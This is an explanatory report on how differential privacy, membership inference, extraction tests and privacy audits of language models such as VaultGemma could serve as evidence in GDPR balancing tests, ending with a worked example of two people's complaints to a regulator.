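*Hubble*'s larger corpus contained 400 billion more tokens but no additional copies of the inserted passages. A developer who collects five times as much of the web will usually also collect more copies of whatever people have copied widely. If the corpus grows by a factor of g and the copies of someone's information grow by a factor of c, then

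new share of the corpus = old share × c ÷ g

If someone appears on only one page of an obscure website, and the text about them doesn't grow with the corpus, a corpus five times as large reduces their share to a fifth. When news sites and blogs across the web have reported on someone's court case, the text about them may grow by about as much as the corpus, so their share would hardly change.

It is also uncertain whether the effect of a person's data depends on its share of the training set or on the absolute number of copies. In *Hubble*, the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus, but Souly and colleagues needed roughly the same number of planted documents whatever their share of the data. One possible explanation is that Souly and colleagues used their larger training sets to train larger models, which need fewer copies. If the absolute number also matters for personal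 information, the person in the court case could become easier to find as the corpus grows.

Someone who wrote a few ordinary pages that nobody copied can therefore reasonably expect their trace to fade as the training set grows, provided that the model doesn't grow as fast as its data. People whose information appears in many places, or whose data is unlike everyone else's, have little reason to expect this. For example, a patient with a rare disease becomes less exposed when a hospital adds others with the same disease to its training data, but adding thousands of patients with broken arms may make no difference.

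## What does differential privacy guarantee to each person?

People with unusual data can't count on a large training set to hide them, but the limit that differential privacy sets covers them too.

The limit has two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ by one unit and for any outcome,

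probability of the outcome with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other dataset + δ

An outcome can be anything that someone might observe about the finished model. Suppose 1% of models trained without a certain woman's medical record produce text saying that she has diabetes. With an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, training on her record can raise that share to at most 2.7%.

The δ allows for rare exceptions. A program that published each record in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition even with an ε of zero. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below one divided by the number of units. For VaultGemma, Google's language model with one billion parameters, δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion passages of 1,024 tokens, so a program that published passages this way with that δ would publish 1.4 of them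 on average. The values of ε and δ alone don't rule out such a failure, but Google's training does not fail in this all-or-nothing way because it relies on noise, which provides protection that weakens gradually.

### How certain can an observer become?

An observer who wants to know whether a person's data was used starts with some odds and updates them after examining the model. The definition limits how much the model can add. If δ is small enough to ignore,

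odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

The likelihood ratio that LiRA estimates therefore can't exceed e^ε. With an ε of 1, an observer who starts at even odds can become at most 73% certain that the person's data was used in training. With an ε of 8, the limit is 99.97%.

The same definition restricts every membership test. Applying it once to the outcome "the test flags the person" and once to "the test does not flag the person" gives two limits, and the lower one counts:

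true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positive rate − δ)

| ε | Odds rise by at most | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 0.1% | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.73% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 times | 98.2% | 5.2% | 55% |
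| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 75% | 99.97% |

All the percentages are upper limits. With an ε of 8, a stranger with no particular reason to suspect that someone was in a dataset could still become up to 75% certain of it, but real tests may not reach that limit.

A single pair of ε and δ also describes private training rather poorly, because the same training satisfies many pairs, with a larger ε for a smaller δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) recommends reporting one number that summarizes all these pairs. This number is an upper limit on μ, the distance between two bell curves that f-INE estimates for influence. In one of the paper's examples, a test with a 10% false positive rate can find at most 61% of members, which corresponds to a μ of about 1.6. A judge would probably find the 61% easier to use than an ε.

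### Clipping, noise and a running total

Nearly all private training of neural networks uses a method called DP-SGD. Despite a decade of research, no other algorithm offers a better tradeoff between proven privacy and usefulness, according to Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. It changes ordinary training in five steps:

1. Draw a random batch. Each example has the same small chance of being in it, independently of the others. For VaultGemma, the chance was about one in 24,500 and the average batch had 517,989 passages.
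2. Calculate the gradient (the list of slopes) of each example separately.
3. Clip the gradients. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise to every parameter. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C. Google used a σ of 0.614.
5. Update the model and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

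The update from ordinary training becomes

new parameters = old parameters − (step size ÷ batch size) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

Clipping limits each passage's contribution to at most C. Otherwise, a passage full of rare names could have a very large gradient, and the developer would not know how much noise to add to hide it.

For VaultGemma, the noise across all the parameters is about 19,000 times as long as the longest possible gradient. This ratio overstates the protection, because an observer who has the passage can calculate the direction in which it would push the parameters and look only in that direction, where the noise is smaller than the largest possible push. The random batches provide the rest of the protection, because a passage takes part in only about four of the 100,000 training steps and the observer doesn't know which ones.

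Adding up the ε of every step would greatly overstate the total privacy loss, because the noise is new each time and partly cancels out. If an example took part in every step, μ for 100 steps would be only ten times μ for one step. Developers use software that tracks the combined effect more exactly.

The noise doesn't grow with batch size, so the useful signal stands out more in a larger batch. Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* therefore recommends training a much smaller model with much larger batches than usual. A large part of what the developer gives up for privacy is computing power, which goes toward offsetting the noise instead of improving the model.

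### One passage or one person?

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee of ε = 2 applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several passages and combined short documents into one. Someone who wrote 50 short comments on different websites could therefore have text in 50 passages.

What the guarantee means for this person follows from removing the passages one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome with all the passages, P₁ the probability after removing one, and so on. The definition gives

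P₀ ≤ e^ε × P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε × P₂ + δ

Putting the second limit into the first gives

P₀ ≤ e^(2ε) × P₂ + (1 + e^ε) × δ

After k passages, the result is

P₀ ≤ e^(kε) × P_k + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

For 50 passages, ε is 100 instead of 2, and e^100 is a number with 44 digits. With VaultGemma's values, the second term already exceeds 1 for 13 or more passages. No probability can be higher than 1, so the formula then sets no limit.

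Even a single page may count as more than one passage. According to the technical report on *VaultGemma*, Google gave some sources more weight by sampling their documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repetition as a separate unit. For a short page that the model saw seven times, the formula gives an ε of 14.

This formula works for any private algorithm, but it is loose for DP-SGD. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, worked out how to calculate the exact limit for a group of examples. Google has not published such a limit for VaultGemma, but a common approximation for many small noisy steps gives an idea of its size:

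μ ≈ p × √(T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

Here p is the chance that a passage is in a batch and T is the number of steps. For one passage, μ is about 0.05, and a test with 1% false positives would find only about 1.1% of members. This is much lower than the 7.4% that an ε of 2 allows, because that ε mainly describes extremely unlikely outcomes. For 50 passages that all push the parameters in the same direction, μ is about 50 times as large, or 2.3, and the same test could find about half of the people with that many such passages.

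These are estimates, not proven limits, and they assume the worst case, in which every gradient reaches the clipping limit and the observer sees the model after every step. A real person with 50 varied comments would be harder to detect. Still, the same training can protect a single passage almost perfectly while giving its author little assurance of protection.

A developer can protect each person, rather than each text, by clipping gradients per user. In what Chua and colleagues call User-wise DP-SGD, the software draws a batch of users, averages the gradients of several texts by each user, and clips that average. This puts the same limit on each person's influence on a training step, whether they wrote one text or thousands.

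The difference matters because people contribute different amounts of data. In the energy company Enron's emails, which Chua and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the median sender had two emails in the training data and the most active had 5,049. They also tried a simpler method, which keeps at most ten emails per sender and adds enough noise to protect all ten. Without noise, GPT-2 small's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 19.5 equally likely tokens. This number rose to 28.5 with an ε of 8 per sender and 35.2 with an ε of 1. For book summaries, with each book as the unit, the increase was much smaller, from 25.6 without noise to 27.3 with an ε of 1.

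Protecting senders doesn't protect everyone mentioned in the emails. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish this method, which assigns each email only to its sender, from one that assigns it to several people. A person who never writes an email has no protection as a sender, even if hundreds of colleagues discuss them by email. Google writes that when data clearly belongs to particular users, protecting whole users would be better than protecting passages, but its web text wasn't clearly linked to users in this way.

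### What VaultGemma gives up

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 and compared it with a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with a somewhat larger version of GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
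| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares the model's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. The gap is widest on general knowledge questions, many of which depend on facts that few texts mention. According to Google, the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that appears in a single training passage, but it can generally supply one that appears in many.

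Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that the model also makes up more claims. They asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and checked what share of the claims Wikipedia supported. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that Google trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although Wikipedia had none of these articles when OpenAI trained it. People could therefore face more of the false statements that Pesch worries about.

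In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with an ε of 13 or less the model learned none of the facts. The facts filled only 580 sentences per pass, so the noise was large compared with the signal. In a bigger dataset, the repetitions needed would probably be a smaller share of the data.

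Google also tested VaultGemma for memorization. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and the model never produced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some training passages.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, objected that a random sample mostly contains passages that occur once, which models rarely reproduce anyway. They instead tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. With five tries per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

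These results don't contradict the guarantee, because it covers each copy of a passage separately, but they do show how little it protects widely copied text. Diwan and colleagues could not check Google's training data and did not test comparable unseen passages, so some of the matches may have been predictable without memorization. But they report that the model produced the second half of a long, random-looking code when given the first half, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

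They also asked for contact details using common first names. In two of 200 cases, the answer matched a real person. They could not tell whether these matches came from memorization, so the result is weak evidence either way.

No developer appears to have released a larger language model trained with differential privacy from the start, and none of the leading general-purpose models is known to use it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used VaultGemma as its example of a model trained this way. As far as its publications show, Google has applied the method to larger models only during fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) mentions differentially private fine-tuning at Google of models with several billion parameters, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents fine-tuning on a company's own data as the main practical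 use.

Private fine-tuning protects only the data used for fine-tuning. If a hospital privately fine-tunes an ordinary language model on patient records, the guarantee covers the patients but not the people whose web pages the original developer used. The hospital could accurately advertise its training as differentially private, even though the guarantee would not cover a patient's own blog posts in the original training data.

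### An epsilon for each person

The guarantee assumes that every gradient might reach the clipping limit, but most people's gradients are shorter. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter* (Feldman and Zrnic, 2020) gives the example of a neighborhood's average income. Someone who earns close to the average hardly changes it, so a little noise hides that person very well.

When the added noise follows a bell curve, a person's privacy loss at each training step grows with the square of their gradient's length. Someone whose gradient is half the maximum length therefore has a quarter of the maximum loss. Feldman and Zrnic proposed tracking each person's total loss separately and leaving out their data once that total reaches a fixed limit. People with ordinary data can then take part in more steps, while the same limit still applies to everyone.

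In *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022) used individual privacy accounts to measure how much protection each example gets in a particular training run. They estimated the length of each example's gradient a few times per pass through the data and added up the resulting privacy losses.

| Training data | Lowest ε | Median ε | Highest ε |
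|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of objects) | 1.0 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| UTKFace (faces, predicting gender) | 0.1 | not given | 4.5 |

About 35% of the CIFAR-10 photos had the highest value. For handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, about 3% did, and the median was 0.43.

An example's ε and the logarithm of its loss at the end of training had a correlation of more than 0.9 on all the datasets. The privacy guarantee therefore tends to be weakest for the people whose data the model predicts worst. Among the photos, cats had the lowest accuracy and an average ε 44% higher than that of cars, which had the highest accuracy. In the gender classifier, the average ε was 35% higher for faces labeled Asian, the group with the lowest accuracy, than for those labeled Indian, the group with the highest.

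A personal ε would be useful in a dispute because it describes the actual person and training run. But it depends on the person's data, so publishing it can reveal something about that data. If a hospital announced that one patient's ε was 4.5 while nearly everyone else's was below 1, anyone could conclude that the patient's record was unusual, and perhaps guess why. Feldman and Zrnic point out that, for this reason, a personal value is not a formal guarantee by itself.

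Yu and colleagues describe two safe ways to use the values. The developer can tell each person only their own value. They prove that this doesn't weaken anyone else's privacy, because the calculation uses only that person's data and the models, which the training has already made differentially private. The developer can also publish averages and other summaries with a little noise added. With an additional ε of 0.1, the published figures for CIFAR-10 were off by less than 1% on average. A court could get a person's own value from that person, but it would cover only the unit that the developer used, which in these experiments was a single image.

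### Lower limits from audits

The proof behind private training gives an upper limit on ε. An audit gives a lower one, as Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, explain. The auditor attacks the training with a membership test and turns the result into the smallest ε that could explain it. *UniAud* (2025) gives the formula, which leaves out δ:

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

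Attack results also give a lower bound on ε for ordinary training. In Carlini and colleagues' photo experiment, LiRA found 8.4% of the members at a 0.1% false positive rate. The ratio of those rates is 84, and its natural logarithm is 4.4, so nobody could prove an ε below 4.4 for that training, apart from sampling error. For the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted into OLMo 2's training, 3.8% at a 1% false positive rate gives a lower bound of only 1.3. But ordinary training has no proven upper limit on ε, so the true value for the most exposed document could be far higher.

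If an audit finds a higher ε than the proof allows, the proof or the software must be wrong. A low result is much harder to interpret, because the attack may have been weak or the experiment too small. For example, if an auditor trains 1,000 models without a record and the test never wrongly reports it as present, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Even if the test always recognized the record when it was present, the auditor could conclude only that ε is at least 5.8.

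Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit by training one model instead of many. They create many test examples, called canaries, and flip a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), the method's lower limits are valid but can be well below the true value. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues got tighter limits in *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) by using the strength of each canary's signal instead of a yes-or-no guess.

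When auditors train the model many times and use strong attacks, the two limits come close together. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) reports an audit that found a value close to 8 for an image classifier with a proven ε of 8, where earlier audits on ordinary datasets had found less than 1. For a proven ε of 1, it found about 0.75. Modi and colleagues note that audits have since come within about 30% of the proven value under several assumptions about what the attacker can see.

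Audits show that, in the worst case, the protection at an ε of 8 is not much stronger than the stated guarantee. The auditors planted canaries, which were mislabeled images, other strange examples or, in some audits, gradients they chose themselves. An ordinary person's record is usually much harder to detect than a canary.

Modi and colleagues also show how a developer could get a reassuring audit. They added a filter to DP-SGD that leaves out suspiciously unusual examples during training. The proven ε stayed the same, but the ε measured by audits was close to zero. Either the filter improves privacy or existing attacks can't get around it, and they write that they don't know which. Their measured ε is meant to fall when defenses improve and rise when someone invents a better attack, so a developer's audit from last year may be a poor guide to how well an attack would work next year.

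### Rare groups lose the most accuracy

A strict limit lowers accuracy for the reason given in Feldman's argument about rare examples. In the rare bird example, 95% of models trained with the photo classified it correctly, compared with 20% of those trained without it. If the second figure stays at 20%, the first can't exceed 54% with an ε of 1, or 22% with an ε of 0.1. No differentially private training method can avoid this limit, because it follows from the definition.

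Despite this limit, a model can learn a pattern shared by a group if the group is large enough. Suppose a hospital uses all its patients' records in every training step and protects each patient with a μ of 0.5. A pattern that k patients share can then stand out from the accumulated noise by at most k × 0.5 standard deviations. That is 200 standard deviations for 400 adults but only two for four children, which the model could easily miss. The model can learn about a group only to the extent that an observer could detect whether the group as a whole was in the training data, so the protection that hides the four children also keeps the model from learning much about children.

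*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) showed this effect in several tasks. A gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate for black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than without differential privacy. Both clipping and noise contribute to the gap. Examples from small or complicated groups tend to have longer gradients, so clipping shortens them more. These groups also have few gradients, so the same amount of noise obscures more of their contribution.

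Average accuracy also falls, sometimes by a lot. Modi and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 results in which models trained without public data reached about 60% accuracy with an ε of about 1 and just over 80% with an ε of about 8, compared with more than 99% for the best non-private models. Developers therefore often choose a larger ε than they would like, and people with unusual data then get both a weak guarantee and a less accurate model.

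Giving a rare group's examples more weight during training would improve accuracy for that group, but Yu and colleagues warn that it would also weaken the group's privacy. They suggest that the developer collect more data from the group instead. A hospital with four child patients would have to find more children, whose parents may refuse.

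## Which of these numbers could serve as evidence in a balancing test?

A measurement is useful evidence in a balancing test only if it concerns the developer's interest in the data or the effect on the person. A benchmark score can show that a model improved, but not whether it will give out someone's address. A low ε doesn't show that the developer needed the data.

| Measurement | Legal question it can help answer | What it does not show |
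|---|---|---|
| Effect on general performance | Does the developer need this data, and what is it worth? | That the model reveals nothing about the person |
| Influence on particular outputs | Did this data change the model's answers about someone? | That the answers are harmful, or that anyone could extract the text |
| Extraction | Does the model disclose personal data, or can it count as anonymous? | That the model has stored nothing, if the test fails |
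| Membership inference | Did the developer use this data? Can outsiders find out, where that alone is sensitive? | That anyone can read the data |
| ε (differential privacy) | How strong is this safeguard? | How much the person actually adds |

Extraction is the only one of the five that an ordinary person can usually test without the developer's help.

| Measurement | Who can make it | Access and cost | Error to report |
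|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on general performance | The developer | The training data and repeated trainings; affordable for a category of data, but not for one person | The smallest effect that the experiment could have detected |
| Influence on particular outputs | The developer, or anyone if the model and its data are public | Gradients for many training examples; the most accurate method takes several times the computation of training for each answer | How well the estimates match real retraining |
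| Extraction | Anyone who has the text | Cheap; queries are enough, but exact results need token probabilities | False positives on comparable unseen text, and the number of prompts and tries |
| Membership inference | The developer; outsiders mainly with a planted canary or a very similar reference model | Often dozens or hundreds of reference models | The false positive rate, and the share of positive results that would be wrong |
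| ε (differential privacy) | The developer, who has to set it before training | More computation and lower accuracy | δ, the unit of contribution, and the result of an audit |

### Who has to do the testing?

According to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, a developer that considers its model anonymous must be able to document why, in most cases with the results of attacks on the model.

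Some features of a dataset or model make attack tests more urgent. CNIL lists names, faces, exact addresses, duplicates, rare records, and a large number of parameters for the amount of data. In one of its examples, a model predicts lung cancer from air pollution and patients' medical histories. Few of the patients come from certain areas, which CNIL considers enough reason to run the tests.

CNIL recommends starting with simple attacks. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports, and simple queries extract personal data from the web text used in the model's earlier training. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can test this with more advanced attacks. Even if those fail, other attacks may still extract the reports.

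How much a successful attack matters depends on the data. In its guidance *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, considers membership inference more serious for a model trained on patients with dementia or HIV than for one trained on the general population. The same AUC can therefore carry much more weight in one case than in another.

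Some recommended safeguards also make testing harder. The ICO's *Information security and integrity* lists expected measures, including limiting how many queries one person can make and considering whether users need to see the model's confidence. These measures slow down attackers, but also people who want to know what a model reveals about them. A regulator with the power to order access could give an independent expert direct access to the model.

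Standard software would make the tests easier to run. In June 2025, CNIL and three partners began PANAME, an 18-month project to build a library of such tests, at least partly open source. CNIL's call for testers, *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), asks participants whether they can provide reference models and access to internal values such as the loss. It also warns that testing can itself count as processing personal data, and bars participants from basing decisions about individuals on the results. A regulator would therefore probably have to rerun the tests to use them in someone's case.

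The ICO's guidance is not a statutory code, but the ICO is preparing one on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### A low error rate can still produce mostly wrong accusations

An expert who gives a court only the false positive rate can mislead it when the developer trained on few of the candidate documents. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* gives an example in which the developer used 1,000 of a million documents. If a test finds 80% of those 1,000 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, 55.5% of the documents it flags were not used in training.

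Even the 0.1% may be far too low if the training data contains near copies. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained 128 versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on different selections of news articles. Many articles had near copies because news sites publish slightly different versions of the same report. The researchers set LiRA to a false positive rate of 1% for articles with no near copy in the training data. When the training data contained a near copy but not the article itself, LiRA wrongly classified the article as a member in 99.7% of cases.

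If a share π of the unused documents has near copies in the training data, then

false positive rate = (1 − π) × rate without a near copy + π × rate with a near copy

When π is 10%, the real rate is about 10.9% instead of 1%. Removing the closest copies before training did not solve the problem, because less similar copies were enough to make the test give wrong results. Paraphrases in quite different words affected the results much less.

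This error could decide a copyright case, because the developer may have had permission to use the other version. In a privacy case, a near copy usually counts too, and Liu and colleagues detected near copies reliably, with an AUC of 0.98.

### If one person's data adds nothing, why use it?

A developer usually cites a tiny effect on performance in its own defense, but someone who wants their data left out can cite the same figure. If the data adds nothing, the developer doesn't need it, and honoring an objection wouldn't reduce the model's performance.

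The developer can reply that necessity concerns the dataset as a whole, as the Cologne court held. The developer has the better argument here, because excluding all data that adds nothing by itself would leave too little to train a model.

Still, a developer who needs a large dataset may not need all of this one. *SoK* (2025), a review of data minimization, describes methods that search for the smallest set of training examples needed to reach a given performance. A regulator could ask for the results of training on half, 90% and 99% of the data, and on the data without particular categories, such as health forums. These comparisons test necessity at a scale where the effects are large enough to measure.

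Objections are different, because they remove only the people who object. The scaling law for a training set of 15 trillion tokens gives a rough idea of what this costs:

| Data left out | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| One person with 100,000 tokens | 0.00000000016 |
| A random 1% of the data | 0.00024 |
| A random 10% | 0.0025 |
| A random 50% | 0.018 |

Training as a whole lowers the loss by more than 8. The person is therefore right that honoring an objection barely worsens the model, and this remains true if one person in a hundred objects. If enough people object to make the model noticeably worse, the developer can measure that decline and rely on it then.

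The table assumes that the people who object are a random group. If half the writers in a small language object, the model may get much worse in that language. In a hospital model, one child's record can noticeably affect predictions for other children, as with the four children in Koh and Liang's data. In that case, neither side can argue that the contribution is small. The child's record is more useful to other patients than most records are, and the child is easier to detect in the training data.

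Besides any loss in performance, the developer has to find the data. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) suggests that a developer could ask people for the addresses of the web pages concerned and keep an index of the pages it has collected. This takes fairly little effort if the objection comes before training.

Removing a person's data is much harder after training. On the day Meta's training in Europe began, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) told users that an objection would affect only future training. Data already used is part of the model, and at the current state of technology "its influence cannot be removed", according to HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). The developer can train a new model without the data, but that takes the same amount of work whether the person wrote one comment or a thousand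 articles. CNIL accepts that a developer may in principle refuse to retrain a large language model for one public figure. It suggests retraining periodically to handle many requests together, and filtering the model's outputs until then.

The Hamburg statement doesn't show that one person's data has a large influence on a model. Someone who has only the average of a list of incomes can't remove one of them either, even though nobody can read that income from the average. The statement is also consistent with the same authority's earlier view that language models contain no personal data, because data can influence a model without being stored in it. But it does affect the balancing test, because a risk that people can't end later deserves more weight than one they can end.

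So the argument that smallness can support either side is strongest before training. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests to develop an AI system* (2026) recommends letting people object in advance without conditions and waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and using it. These measures may also help the developer meet the necessity test. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025), a presentation by two members of the board's secretariat, notes that technical safeguards can help meet that test.

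### Should a right depend on a measurement?

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an interference with privacy does not depend on whether the data is sensitive or whether the people concerned were inconvenienced. By that reasoning, a developer can't avoid the GDPR by showing that someone's data had no measurable effect.

None of the five measurements should decide whether a person has rights, but a balancing test also has to consider how serious the interference is. CNIL tells developers to assess harm by its likelihood and severity, and they can measure likelihood. A missing measurement should not count against the person, who lacks the training data and computers needed to make one.

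Measuring one person's contribution can also miss harm to a group. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data about one person is valuable largely because of what it reveals about similar people, and that laws built on individual rights tend to overlook this. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) makes the similar point that predictive models can reveal confidential information about people whose data the developer never had.

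Suppose a shop's model learns from thousands of customers which purchases suggest a pregnancy. It can then infer that a woman is pregnant even if her data was not in the training set and her leave-one-out effect is therefore zero. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this inference, because it limits only how much one person's data can change the model.

Measuring a group's contribution instead of one person's partly solves the problem. The shop could train the model with and without data from all pregnant customers and measure how much their data helps it recognize other pregnant women. CNIL also wants developers to consider risks to society, such as discrimination, so the result could count in the balancing test. However, no single customer could prevent the harm by objecting.

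Other harms arise from a combination of steps. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, call a privacy harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

- Every step is lawful by itself.
- The harm would not have happened without each of the steps.
- Together, the steps carry information out of the setting in which the person shared it, against the norms of that setting, and this has a real effect on the person.

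In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature saves this. Later, the chatbot helps with an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

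None of the five measurements would detect this harm, because the information came from the chatbot's saved notes rather than from training. An evaluator would have to test the whole chain, including what the insurer can infer from the form. CNIL's standard for anonymity partly covers this, because it includes additional information that someone could combine with a model's output. But nobody can test every possible combination, so any measurement of the risk will omit some of them.

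### Manipulated scores

People may also try to influence the measurements. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) considers a data market in which sellers earn more for examples that a model memorizes. In the most effective attack, a seller treats an image as a table of numbers and replaces it with its pseudoinverse, a counterpart of 1/x for tables. Just as 1/x changes greatly when x is close to zero, a small change in the image can produce a very different pseudoinverse. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer calculates the score or what the other data looks like.

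The researchers tested this mainly on image classifiers, so it may not work the same way for text. But someone expecting a lawsuit could fill a web page with strange text to make the page look influential. Developers have more opportunities to skew the result, because they choose the test and the prompts and can reword their training data. According to *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), paraphrasing disrupts membership tests while preserving the meaning of the text.

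A regulator can make manipulation harder by using the data as it was before the dispute, having an independent expert choose the prompts, and fixing the method before anyone sees a result. Differential privacy also limits how far a score can rise. If δ is small enough to ignore,

highest possible memorization score = (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

That is 0.46 for an ε of 1 and 0.05 for an ε of 0.1, however strange the example.

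Even a genuine score should not be used by itself to set a price or prove harm. A wrongly labeled photo, for example, can have a high memorization score and still make the model worse.

### A file for two people

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot's language model on 15 trillion tokens of public web text, and two people complain to a regulator. Jonas has a common name and wrote 50 short comments totaling about 2,000 tokens. Marta has a unique surname and wrote 500 articles totaling a million tokens. Thirty websites also carry a short text about her that mentions her illness.

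The regulator should first have the developer search the training data for the names and web pages of both people, including near copies and texts by others. If the developer has deleted the data, a membership test might still work on all of Marta's articles together, as it did for the collections that Banaei and colleagues tested. But she would have to find comparable texts that the developer did not use.

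Next, the regulator should request 1,000 answers to ordinary questions about each person, with the chatbot's web search turned off because, as CNIL warns, a search can add information that isn't in the model. As a control, the developer should ask the same questions about invented people. It should also calculate the extraction probability of the passages about each person, and state the model's ε or confirm that the model has none.

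The results might look like this. The effects on the loss come from the scaling law, and the other figures are invented.

| | Jonas | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Own text in the training data | 2,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Pages by others about the person | 0 | 30 |
| Increase in loss without the person's own text | 0.000000000003 | 0.0000000016 |
| Answers that reveal a true private fact | 0 of 1,000 | 60 of 1,000 |
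| Answers that state the same fact about an invented person | – | 2 of 1,000 |
| Tries for a 95% chance of extracting the most exposed passage | more than a billion | about 150 |
| ε | none | none |

Marta's text has 500 times as much effect on general performance as Jonas's, but both effects are far too small to matter. The answers distinguish the two cases. With 1,000 answers, the true rate for Marta is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. For Jonas it could still be as high as 0.3%, so the file should give that upper limit instead of a risk of zero.

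An influence estimate is worth computing only for Marta, because the model's output reveals something about her. Suppose the estimate is that the rate would fall from 6% to 5% without her own articles, to 1% without the thirty pages by others, and to 0.2% without either. Then an objection covering only her own writing, like the one Meta offered its users, would hardly help.

The developer can leave both people's texts out of the next model's training data with almost no loss of performance. Jonas's results give little reason to act on the current model too, but Marta needs protection now. A filter could stop the chatbot from revealing her illness. CNIL prefers filters that recognize any personal data over a list of people who have objected, because blocking particular names could reveal who is on the list.

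### Reporting the most exposed people beside the average

Jonas and Marta complained, but most people in the training data don't know what the model reveals about them. To find out how many are in Marta's position, the regulator could have the developer test a random sample of 10,000 people. If the model generated 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each for every person, the test would produce a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 15 trillion used for training.

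Suppose the model reveals a private fact in 6% of answers about ten of these 10,000 people and in none of the answers about the rest. The average is only 0.006%, or six answers in 100,000, but if the training data covers 50 million people, ten in 10,000 corresponds to about 50,000 people as exposed as Marta. Because this estimate relies on only ten cases, the true number could be from about 24,000 to 92,000. The report should give this range next to the average.

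A random sample can also miss a small group entirely. If the model exposes one person in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 includes no one who is exposed. The developer should also test people with rare names, unusual records or records with many near copies, as CNIL's warning signs suggest. It should report these results separately, because results from people chosen for their high risk can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

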